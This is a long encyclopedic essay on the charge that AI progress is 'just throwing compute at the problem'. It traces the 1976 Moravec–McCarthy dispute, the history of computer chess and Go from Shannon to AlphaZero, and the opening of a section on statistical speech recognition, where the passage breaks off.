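# The charge that AI progress is "just throwing compute at the problem"

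## What the brute-force objection claims

The brute-force objection is the charge that an artificial intelligence (AI) program succeeded merely because its makers gave it far more computing power than earlier programs had, and that its success shows no insight. Critics raise it when a program beats a champion or passes a hard exam. They have raised it against chess programs, speech recognizers and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

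Two documents from Stanford University, written less than three weeks apart in May 1976, record an early version of the dispute. Hans Moravec was a student there, trying to make a robot vehicle steer by camera, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was his adviser. On May 12 Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, argued that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too weak to match a human brain, and that this gap explained much of the field's disappointing progress. He compared AI research to early aviation. Designers with weak engines struggle to get off the ground, he wrote, but "with enough power anything will fly", and they can refine the aerodynamics once they have some bad airplanes to learn from. He said AI researchers already had "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and lacked only machines fast enough to run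 them.

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (May 29, 1976), McCarthy called the essay's sentence about known solutions "simply false". He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. But he granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power".

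The two were closer than their sharp phrases suggest. Moravec expected progress to need "occasional insights into sub-problems" as well as bigger machines. They disagreed about whether insights or machines were in short supply.

### Moravec's estimate

Moravec based his figure on vision because physiologists understood the first stages of the eye fairly well. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so he treated its signal as a million-pixel picture. The eye handles about ten such pictures a second. The visual cortex, which processes them, is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on a picture, such as picking out edges. He therefore assumed that the brain applies a thousand operations to each picture, or 10,000 operations a second, each on all million pixels.

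He then timed the same kind of operation on a PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. Subtracting the local average from every point of a 256 × 256 pixel picture took at least 10 seconds. A million-pixel picture is about sixteen times larger and would take 160 seconds. The PDP-10 was therefore too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture, Moravec reduced this by "an order of magnitude", to about 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone.

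Moravec made a separate calculation for the whole brain. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to switch a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits of change a second. He put the PDP-10 at no more than 10 million. The ratio is a few million, which he rounded to one million. Two years later, in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) reconciled the two results by noting that the visual cortex makes up about a tenth of the brain.

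These numbers are rough, and Moravec admitted that some of his assumptions were "not unassailable". The estimate depends heavily on the factor of a thousand for the thickness of the cortex, which holds only if the cortex computes as intensively as the retina. A larger gap in the argument is that an estimate of this kind gives an amount of calculation without specifying what the machine should calculate.

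McCarthy replied that, by Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. A newer model, the KL-10, would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time on his research. If a brute-force solution to vision existed, he could run it overnight on a single photograph and show everyone the result. McCarthy didn't state the conclusion, but he clearly implied that nobody had such a solution, since nobody had shown such a result.

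Moravec kept the disputed sentence. It reappears word for word in his *Intelligent Machines* (1977), where he thanks McCarthy among others for suggestions and proofreading, and in the 1978 version of his *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). Moravec partly answers McCarthy in the 1978 version. His vehicle program needed several minutes for each camera frame, and he often had to run it for tens of frames, which took hours, before he could judge a change. He could not reasonably try ideas that made the program another 10 or 100 times slower, because they would have taken days or weeks to test. This is a good reason to want faster machines, but McCarthy had the better argument about the disputed sentence. The word "known" in it is still unjustified, because a researcher who needs many experiments to find a method does not yet have one.

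### How the dates moved

In 1976 a thousand dollars bought a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them. Moravec also forecast that computing would become a hundred times cheaper in the next five years and ten times cheaper again in the five after that. He concluded that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million such machines, "putting human equivalence within reach".

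In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described his earlier view as "contrary to the orthodoxy in AI at the time". He recalled that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, Guillén Torres reports a 1978 version of the joke that called for 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Moravec remembered his own first plan as an effort on the scale of the Apollo program, costing a few billion dollars, far more than the million dollars in the 1976 essay. His estimates and dates later changed.

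| When he made the estimate | Operations a second for human equivalence | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 1 trillion (a million PDP-10s) | $1 million of hardware, about 1986 |
| End of the 1970s | no new figure | a supercomputer, in about 20 years, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | a $10,000 computer, about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | a $1,000 personal computer, about 2030 |

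The 1976 forecast was wrong even about hardware. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the strongest experimental supercomputers at a few million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and their price at tens of millions of dollars. A PDP-10 delivered just under 1 MIPS, so the equivalent of a million PDP-10s still cost tens of times what he had expected, a dozen years after the date he had given. His estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain had also grown a hundredfold.

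Moravec attributed AI's slow progress in between to a lack of computing power. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, because research groups bought cheaper machines as computing got cheaper. If he was right, hardly anyone ran the experiment he had proposed. Thirty years of modest results on weak computers fit both his explanation and McCarthy's view that the field was short of ideas.

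Hardware did become cheap. Around 2009, a writer for the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, noted that about $500 now bought a couple of teraflops (a few trillion operations a second), which put a machine on the scale Moravec had described "within reach of a hobbyist". The writer had expected such machines around 2020. In 2007, the same writer had observed that nobody yet had working algorithms for general intelligence. McCarthy had not changed his view either. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a question-and-answer article for lay readers, he gave his opinion that the machines of 30 years earlier, the era of the PDP-10, had already been "fast enough if only we knew how to program them".

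### Compute, brute force and built-in knowledge

Moravec and McCarthy disagreed partly because of their wording. Moravec used "compute power" to mean a rate, measured in bits per second. In AI today, "compute" usually means the total amount of calculation used to train or run a system. The common unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A slow machine can reach the same total as a fast one if it runs for longer, which is why McCarthy could turn a shortage of speed into a wait of 44 hours. The scale he dismissed in 1976 is now ordinary. A billion PDP-10s would carry out about 10^15 instructions a second, and researchers now measure large training runs in petaflop/s-days, each a day of calculation at 10^15 operations a second.

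In the narrow sense, "brute force" means trying every possibility, such as all thousand settings of a three-dial lock. This requires a complete list of candidates and a way to recognize the right one. A lock has both, and so in principle does chess, because its rules fix the legal moves and define checkmate. But in 1976 nobody could list the possible descriptions of a photograph or write a test for the correct one. In the loose sense, brute force covers any method that gains mainly from more compute or more data. Moravec's thousand filters per picture are brute force only in this loose sense. McCarthy's "simply false" is persuasive largely because it relies on the narrow sense.

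Search methods come closest to the narrow sense. A search program examines large numbers of possibilities, such as moves in a game or steps in a proof, and picks the best it finds. Most don't examine every possibility, because they use heuristics (rules of thumb that estimate how close a position is to the goal) to drop unpromising lines early.

Programmers can also give a program built-in knowledge by writing facts about the task, or its structure, directly into the code. McCarthy's article gives the example of MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. Its builders interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules. Within its limits, MYCIN did better than medical students and practicing doctors, but it had no concept of a patient, a hospital or death.

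The alternative is learning, in which a program adjusts itself from examples. Moravec's 1998 paper describes how software that reads printed text shifted from built-in knowledge to learning. Programs of the late 1980s, on computers of about 10 MIPS, relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters and learned very little. After computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best later ones learned everything that way. His dates show that learning and computing power rose together, though they don't by themselves show that computing power was the cause. Still, they explain why the loose sense of "brute force" caught on, because a method that learns can use more compute without anyone writing more rules.

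### Four claims in one objection

People who dismiss a result as brute force may mean any of four things, and they often mean several at once.

The **insight claim** is that people learn nothing about intelligence or the task from the result. The thief who opens the three-dial lock knows no more about locks than before. McCarthy complained that chess programs were "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". Others had compared chess to the fruit fly, which geneticists breed to study inheritance. McCarthy extended the comparison, saying that computer chess had developed as genetics would have if geneticists after 1910 had bred fruit flies for racing.

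McCarthy's remarks on the board game Go illustrate the **generality claim**, that a method which works on one task will not carry over to others. Go players mentally divide the board into groups of stones, analyze each group and then consider how the groups affect one another. Chess programs lack this ability, he wrote. They treat the position as a whole and make up for it with thousands or even millions of times as much computation. He was thinking of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He thought the missing ability mattered more in Go, where programs in 2007 were "very bad players". Methods that don't rely on heavy computation can also be narrow. MYCIN, which used the knowledge of specialists, was useless outside blood infections.

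The **plateau claim** is that adding compute to the same task will soon stop helping, or will never reach the goal no matter how much anyone adds. McCarthy's doubt about a billion-fold increase is an example.

The **cost claim** is that a result takes far more resources than it is worth. Some of the best examples come from Moravec, even though he advocated raw computing power. In 1978 he estimated that 10,000 of the largest scientific computers, running together with the right program, should equal one human mind. They would cost $100 billion, "an offer easily refused". Twenty years later he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

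A critic can hold one of these claims without the others. Someone may think we learn nothing about thought from a chess machine and still expect a larger one to win every game. McCarthy expected AI research to overcome its weakness at Go "sooner or later". Events can refute some of these claims but not others, so it matters which one a critic is making.

### What outcomes can test

The generality and plateau claims are forecasts. If a critic claims that a method will fail on Go, or that it will stop improving at ten times the present compute, other people can test this by building the system.

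The cost claim is partly a forecast about prices, and such forecasts can be wrong. The hundred-billion-dollar machine of 1978 was to match a million PDP-10s, or about a trillion operations a second. In 2004 Moravec noted that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. That is roughly ten times the power for less than a ten-thousandth of the price. The two figures don't count exactly the same kind of operation, but the gap is too large for that to change the conclusion. An objection based on the 1978 price no longer held 26 years later. Whether the Virginia Tech machine was worth $6 million is a separate question that depends on what its owners wanted from it.

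The insight claim is a judgment about what is worth knowing, so no score can refute it. McCarthy's article says that whenever people outperform computers, or computers "use a lot of computation to do as well as people", the program's designers lack understanding of the mental mechanisms involved. By this rule, only a program that succeeds with little computation counts as evidence of understanding. Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known case for rejecting the rule, but another victory for a large machine is no reason to accept or reject it. McCarthy also made a testable forecast, though without a date, that once researchers understood the mechanisms of chess better, they would be able to build human-level programs that compute far less.

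Many predictions are hard to test because they are hedged or have no date. McCarthy's sentence about a billion-fold increase has both problems. He wrote that there was "no guarantee" of success, which is weaker than predicting failure, and he was writing only about "the current ideas in artificial intelligence". Moravec's 1976 forecast had a date and a price, so it could be checked, and it was wrong. Testing the brute-force objection fairly therefore means establishing who predicted what, in which words and by when, before turning to what happened. It also means checking whether the method that later succeeded was the one the critic had in mind. If a system with the power of a billion PDP-10s reaches human-level vision through a way of learning that nobody had in 1976, Moravec was right that the power was needed, and McCarthy's sentence has not been refuted.

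## Chess and Go

People argued about brute force in chess before anyone had a working chess program, which the historian Nathan Ensmenger dates to 1957 in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011). In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, explained how a computcould choose its moves, and he worried that his method relied "too much" on brute force. He sketched one design that examines every move and another that examines only the promising ones, and programmers argued over the two for decades.

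### Shannon's two designs

A perfect player would follow every line of play to the end of the game. Shannon estimated that there are 10^120 such lines. A machine that handled one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Brute force, in the narrow sense of checking every line, has therefore never been an option in chess. A program has to stop searching after a few moves and estimate which side has the better position.

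Shannon's estimate was a formula that gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It took off half a point for each badly placed pawn, added a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracted the opponent's total, calculated the same way. In a procedure called minimax, the program applies the formula to the positions at the end of its search and works backward, assuming that each side will pick its best move. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best reply leaves White with +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first.

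Shannon's type A program considers every legal move down to a fixed depth. He assumed about 30 legal moves per position, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for one move by each side and a billion for three moves each. Even at a "very optimistic" million evaluations a second, the machine would take more than 16 minutes per move. He also expected it to play badly, because it would often stop calculating in the middle of an exchange of pieces and count a queen as won when it was about to lose its own.

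A type B program follows checks and captures until the position settles, and it skips moves that look pointless. Shannon had evidence that strong players do something similar. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and one of them considered 16 variations and 44 positions.

Shannon preferred type B, but he thought even that design relied too much on calculation. A master knows hundreds or thousands of standard situations, and Shannon thought a program that recognized them would be much more efficient. He still thought a programmer should make the computer calculate more than people do instead of copying the human player, because computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognition. Some selection would limit the number of variations the program examined.

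### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning, which is missing from Shannon's paper, made deep search practical by letting a program skip positions that cannot affect its choice. In Shannon's example, the program works through Black's three replies to the first move and finds that White can get at least +1. It then finds a reply to the second move that leaves White with −7. Black will never allow White more than that, so the program abandons the second move without looking at the other two replies. If it happens to look first at the −6 reply to the third move, it can stop there as well, reaching the same decision after examining five positions instead of nine.

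How much work the program saves depends on the order in which it looks at moves. If it always tries the best move first, then with *b* moves in each position and an even depth of *d* half-moves (a half-move is one side's turn), it evaluates only 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1 final positions instead of *b*^*d*. People usually round this to *b*^(*d*/2). The exponent is halved because the program needs only one good reply to show that a move is bad. A typical position has about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go, which gives the following figures for a search eight half-moves deep.

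| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Every line | about 2.3 trillion | about 1.5 × 10^19 |
| Best case, rounded formula | about 1.5 million | about 3.9 billion |
| Best case, exact formula | about 3.0 million | about 7.8 billion |

Ensmenger credits alpha-beta pruning to a 1958 program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw, and adds that several others, including McCarthy, seem to have invented it at about the same time. The technique complicates any description of chess programs as brute force, because a program that uses it ignores nearly all of the positions yet gives the same answer as one that examines everything to the same depth. The saving comes from reasoning about games, and discovering it didn't require a faster machine.

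### Full-width search takes over

Early programmers tried both designs. Course notes from UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* list a type A program on the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos that played on a reduced board of 36 squares. It took 12 minutes to look four half-moves ahead and could beat weak players. A type B program on the IBM 704 looked equally far ahead on the full board in eight minutes and played like a "passable amateur". With so little computing power, leaving moves out was the obvious choice.

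Early chess programs that discarded unpromising moves without searching them, a method called forward pruning, also discarded some good ones. Shannon had warned that a preliminary screening must not discard moves that merely look bad, such as one that leaves a piece open to capture, because these are often very strong. Nobody managed to write a reliable screening rule. In *AI as Sport*, a review of a book on computer chess, McCarthy (1997) conceded that programs improved when programmers gave up forward pruning, because the early ones "sometimes pruned good moves".

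David Slate and Larry Atkin at Northwestern University wrote the program that settled the choice between selective and full-width search. McCarthy dates their change of method to about 1969, but the selective versions lasted a few years longer, and Chess 4.0, the first of the full-width series, appeared in 1973. Ensmenger writes that after its tournament success, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective, or type B, approach. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page attributes the reversal to more processing power and "more efficient brute force algorithms".

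Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, then measured how much looking further ahead improved a chess machine's play. Around 1980, he made copies of Belle, a machine he had built at Bell Laboratories, play one another with different search depths but no other differences. Each extra half-move of depth added roughly 200 points on the scale that chess federations use to rate players. A player with a 200-point advantage can expect to score about 76 percent. The gains shrank somewhat at the greatest depths he tried, but continued.

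Thompson's result made progress predictable, but progress still took a lot of computing power. Ensmenger writes that the performance of minimax "scaled linearly" with hardware, which is true of the number of positions a program can examine but not of the depth it can search. Even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, each extra half-move multiplies the work by about six, the square root of 35. Programmers therefore had to multiply their computing power for each roughly equal step in strength, and for a few decades the computer industry made that possible.

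### Deep Blue

In February 1996, IBM's Deep Blue won its first game against Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, but lost the match 4–2. An improved version won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. This was the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion in a match, and the team received the Fredkin Prize for it (Peterson, 1997, *Silicon Champions of the Game*).

The machine was a supercomputer of 30 linked units, each with 16 chips built only for chess, according to its designers' slides for Hot Chips, a processor design conference. It examined an average of 200 million positions a second. That is 200 times the speed Shannon had thought very optimistic, and it would have cut his 16-minute search to five seconds. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001), a survey of game-playing programs, puts Kasparov's rate at two positions a second.

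Hardware alone would not have let Deep Blue search as deeply as it did. Ensmenger gives its average depth as six to eight moves. A complete search six moves deep for each side, with 35 possible moves at every turn, involves about 3.4 × 10^18 final positions, which Deep Blue would have needed more than 500 years to evaluate. Alpha-beta pruning could at best have cut that to 18 seconds. Schaeffer credits the success of game programs to "major algorithmic insights" and a better understanding of the problems as well as to hardware.

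Deep Blue also contained a great deal of built-in chess knowledge. It evaluated positions using roughly 8,000 features, according to a 2002 paper by three of its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu. One feature concerned rooks, which are strong on files (columns of the board) that no pawn blocks. If a pawn blocked the file but could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave it, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value it would have on an open file. The builders considered this feature critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. They had added many others after experts analyzed games that earlier versions had lost.

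The conference slides call chip speed "secondary". The designers wanted to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of computers. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) also describes speed as secondary, though still important, and mentions that the team changed the weights of positional features between games of the 1997 match. Engineers have a motive to stress the clever parts of their work, but these features took up chip space that could have gone to faster search, which suggests that the team did consider speed secondary.

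Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge, which seems right. It was a brute-force machine in the loose sense, since its advantage over other programs came largely from the number of positions it examined. But its chess knowledge came from people, who entered it by hand.

### What the critics said

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would be able to beat everyone. A program that good, he wrote, would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people, and it might prefer to talk about poetry. Ernest Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter labeled the prediction a speculation and gave no date. Deep Blue still refuted it, because it could only play chess.

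By then Hofstadter had changed his mind. "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told a reporter, in remarks The Spokesman-Review printed in February 1996. He added that one can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". A single game had persuaded him, in a match that Kasparov won. Ensmenger presents the remarks as a response to Deep Blue's 1997 victory, which came fifteen months later.

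Kasparov drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same game. In the Time article *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he called a pawn sacrifice by the computer "a wonderful and extremely human move" and said it was his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. The two men agreed about how well the machine had played but disagreed about whether good play is evidence of intelligence when it comes from calculation. Shannon had predicted in 1950 that a skillful chess program would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. A Scientific American article on computer chess made the same point forty years later.

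After the 1996 match, Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He later admitted he was wrong. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) agrees that the machine was unintelligent, because it could not recognize a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. But McDermott rejected the argument that its search was too "blind" to count as thinking. He imagined a grandmaster whose skill comes from comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied. When the right one occurs to him, people call it insight, but if a computer did the same, everyone could see it laboriously checking all 10,000. McDermott argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. He too compared Deep Blue to an airplane, but to argue that it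 did think about chess, since nobody denies that airplanes fly.

This is a good answer to anyone who says that a calculating machine cannot, in principle, be intelligent. It does not show that Deep Blue taught researchers much about intelligence, which was McCarthy's concern. In *AI as Sport* he estimated that such play took many millions of times as much computing as a human player uses. He compared computer chess to breeding racing fruit flies because he objected to the goal. He thought programmers had pursued tournament victories and, in doing so, thrown away mechanisms that harder problems would require.

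McCarthy listed what the chess programs of 1997 lacked. People discard most moves without analyzing them. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had already failed in a parallel position, whereas the 1997 programs rejected the same moves millions of times. Programs also couldn't analyze parts of the board separately, as Go players do, which McCarthy called partitioning. He proposed a thought experiment with a chessboard 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thought human players would do almost as well as on a normal board, but existing programs could no longer search deeply. He wanted tournaments with severe limits on computing, perhaps one second a move on identical machines, and he stated that champion-level play was possible with "enormously less computation".

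McCarthy was largely right about this last point. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points out of 10. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Kasparov (2018) wrote that a smartphone app can be stronger than Deep Blue. Some of the improvement came from forward pruning, which programmers had abandoned in the 1970s. The Chessprogramming wiki describes today's programs as closer to type A but with some features of type B. None of these improvements required the understanding of human thought that McCarthy had hoped chess would produce.

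Ensmenger, a historian, makes a similar complaint. He argues that minimax crowded out research that might have taught more, because it was easy to program, hard to break and certain to improve with the next computer. Computer chess, he writes, "ultimately produced little in terms of fundamental theoretical insights". He may overstate the case. McCarthy mentions work that used chess for scientific purposes, such as Barbara Liskov's finding that textbook advice on certain endgames is less a procedure than a way to tell whether one position improves on another. But McCarthy also says that such work was hard to fund. A program manager at DARPA, the American military research agency, once asked him to keep any mention of the agency's support out of a student's dissertation on chess combinations.

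### Were they bad losers?

Sutton (2019) writes in *The Bitter Lesson* that most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game and looked on Deep Blue's success with dismay. He writes that they "were not good losers" and said that brute force might have won this time, but it was not a general strategy and not how people played chess.

He names none of these researchers, and his description fits the history poorly. If Ensmenger is right, programmers had almost entirely abandoned selective methods by the late 1970s. In 1997, most chess programmers were writing search programs. The best-known complaints came from outside this group, from a founder of AI who thought chess had become a sport and from cognitive scientists who had hoped it would reveal something about the mind. McDermott also admitted his error gracefully.

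Sutton's claim about what the critics wanted is better supported. McCarthy plainly regretted that the programs that modeled human thinking had lost. But both statements that Sutton presents as excuses were true. Deep Blue did not play as people do, and its method did not carry over to Go, the next game that researchers cared about. Sutton himself says that success in Go took another 20 years and depended on learning, which "did not play a big role" in the 1997 machine.

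### Why Go resisted

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points and try to surround territory. As the table above shows, even perfect alpha-beta pruning leaves billions of positions after eight half-moves, a small fraction of a game that often lasts more than 200. Judging who is ahead was an equally serious obstacle for programmers. Counting pieces gives a rough idea in chess, but nothing so simple works in Go, because the value of a stone depends on whether its group will survive, which may not be clear for another hundred moves.

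For decades, people who doubted that exhaustive search would work in Go were right. McCarthy wrote in 1997 that with up to 361 moves in a position, "even computers must forward prune". He also made the stronger claim that Go programs were weak because partitioning was "absolutely necessary" for the game and nobody knew how to make computers do it well. When Ensmenger published his history in 2011, the best programs still played like advanced amateurs.

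The first big improvement came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. Rémi Coulom introduced it in his program Crazy Stone, and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published an influential version that year. A program using this method starts from the current position and moves down a tree of possibilities, choosing a promising branch at each step. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it adds that position. It then plays the rest of the game with random or nearly random moves and records the winner at every position it passed on the way down. After many thousands of such games, it plays the move it has tried most often.

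To choose a branch, the program has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári's rule picks the move with the highest value of *w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N*/*n*), where *w* is the number of wins for the move, *n* the number of times the program has tried it, *N* the total number of trials from that position and *c* a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and one move has 60 wins in 100 trials while another has 5 in 10. The first scores about 0.82 and the second about 1.19, so the program tries the second next, although it has won a smaller share of its trials. As the trials accumulate, the second term of the formula shrinks and the program tries the better move most often.

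This solved much of the evaluation problem, because anyone can count the score of a finished game. It also concentrated the search on a small part of the tree without a hand-written rule for what to leave out. The method improves steadily with more computing power. In 2008 a program called MoGo, running on 800 processor cores, beat a professional who had given it a nine-stone head start, which is a very large handicap. Crazy Stone beat another professional with a four-stone head start in 2013. Professionals were still far ahead in even games, and many in the field expected them to stay ahead for another decade.

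### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui by 5 games to 0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, by 4 to 1.

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. DeepMind trained one network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict the next move, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate from a position alone which side would win. During a game, AlphaGo used the first network to choose which moves to examine, and evaluated the resulting positions by combining the second network's estimate with results of fast simulated games.

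In Shannon's terms, AlphaGo is a type B program. He had proposed one function to choose which moves to explore and another to score positions, and AlphaGo learned both. Shannon had also considered programs that would adjust their own scoring based on the results of their games, but found the methods he could think of impractical. David Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind reported that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. But each evaluation took far more arithmetic than one of Deep Blue's, and the strongest version ran on more than a thousand ordinary processors and well over a hundred graphics chips. AlphaGo was brute force only in the loose sense of using a lot of computation, so critics' predictions that full-width search would fail in Go did not apply to it.

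Human games helped train the early versions of AlphaGo, but AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, did not need them. It started with random play and learned only from games against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a stronger successor that had learned partly from human play.

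In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus objected to the suggestion that AlphaGo Zero had learned from a blank slate, because DeepMind's researchers had built in the tree search and a network structure suited to patterns on a grid. DeepMind's own measurements support him on the importance of search. The full program reached a rating of 5,185, but its network reached only 3,055 when choosing moves without search. Marcus's point is less damaging to Sutton, who counts search as one of the two general methods that researchers should build in. The two men disagree mainly about whether to call search knowledge.

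Later research found a gap in what such programs learn. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a free program based on AlphaGo Zero's design. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at settings that were otherwise superhuman. Its main trick was to let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surround the group, which KataGo failed to recognize was in danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without help from a computer. McCarthy had said that programs would have to analyze groups of stones as people do. Programs became stronger than any professional without anyone teaching them to do this, but this evidence suggests that they do not analyze groups quite as people do and sometimes lose as a result.

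### AlphaZero and Stockfish

DeepMind next applied almost the same program, which it called AlphaZero, to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In a 1,000-game match published in 2018, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional chess programs, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. Stockfish used alpha-beta search and an evaluation function that people had written and refined over many years. It examined about 60 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined about 60,000.

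These figures leave out the computation AlphaZero used to learn, so they don't show that understanding beat brute force. DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the program's practice games. During the match, AlphaZero still had to run a large neural network for every position it considered, so examining a thousandth as many positions as its opponent did not mean doing a thousandth of the arithmetic. AlphaZero shifted compute from searching during the game to learning beforehand, and it did away with hand-written chess knowledge.

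Nielsen takes this as support for Sutton's claim that general methods which use more computing ultimately win. He also points out that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, which is very likely, since no laboratory then had anything close to the computing power needed to train AlphaZero. Deep Blue's builders were right to write in chess knowledge by hand.

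In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network of a kind that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi programs. It could score positions quickly on an ordinary processor. They kept alpha-beta search rather than adopting AlphaZero's method, and the program still examined tens of millions of positions a second. For a while Stockfish used both the network and its old hand-written scoring formula, which the developers removed in 2023. Some of the early networks had learned from positions that Stockfish had scored with that formula.

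### How the four claims fared

The plateau claim was wrong about chess. Full-width programs kept getting stronger as computers got faster, from the early 1970s until one of them beat the world champion. The claim was right about exhaustive search in Go. Nobody has made a strong Go program that way, and given the numbers, there is no reason to think anyone will. McCarthy's more specific claim about partitioning was wrong, at least as a claim about what programmers would have to build in.

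The **generality claim** has almost the reverse record. It was right about Deep Blue, which played only chess and whose evaluation was useless for anything else, but wrong about the method that succeeded at Go, since AlphaZero learned three games with one design. Its successor MuZero, which Nielsen also discusses, added 57 Atari games. However, all of these tasks have a score and a computer can easily play them millions of times, so success at them is weak evidence about tasks that lack these advantages.

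Whether the **insight claim** holds depends on what counts as insight. McCarthy and Ensmenger were right that tournament chess explained little about human thought. But researchers did learn that champion-level chess does not require human thought, which Hofstadter had not expected. The case for insight is stronger in Go, because people have learned about the game itself. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021 and found that the quality of human decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared, and that players departed more often from familiar moves. The programs do not explain why their moves are good, so professionals have had to work that out for themselves.

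The cost claim was reasonable when critics made it but became weaker with time. According to Ensmenger, IBM spent millions of dollars on a machine that played six games before the company took it apart. Twelve years later, a phone could play at that level. Go followed the same course more quickly. In 2019 David Wu reported that his Go program KataGo, after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips, had surpassed a Facebook program trained with about 50 times as much computing. Most of the reduction in computing came from general improvements in training, but some came from building a few facts about Go into the program.

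## Speech recognition and machine translation

Unlike chess and Go, speech recognition (turning recorded speech into text) and machine translation have no fixed rules or clear winner. Nobody has written down the complete rules of English, and two good translators will translate the same sentence differently. In the early 1970s, many researchers thought computers would need built-in knowledge of sounds, grammar and meaning to do either task. A group at IBM instead relied mainly on statistics from recordings and large collections of text, and this approach came to dominate both fields. Its critics raised much the same objections as the critics of chess programs.

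### Choosing the most probable words

Frederick Jelinek, who took over IBM's speech group in 1972, was an information theorist, and he treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. Jelinek, in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), an address he gave on receiving a lifetime achievement award, explains the method. A speaker chooses a string of words, W. The recognizer receives only a string of sounds, A, which IBM's system recorded as one of 200 symbols for each hundredth of a second. It then has to find the words that most probably produced those sounds. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives

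P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A)

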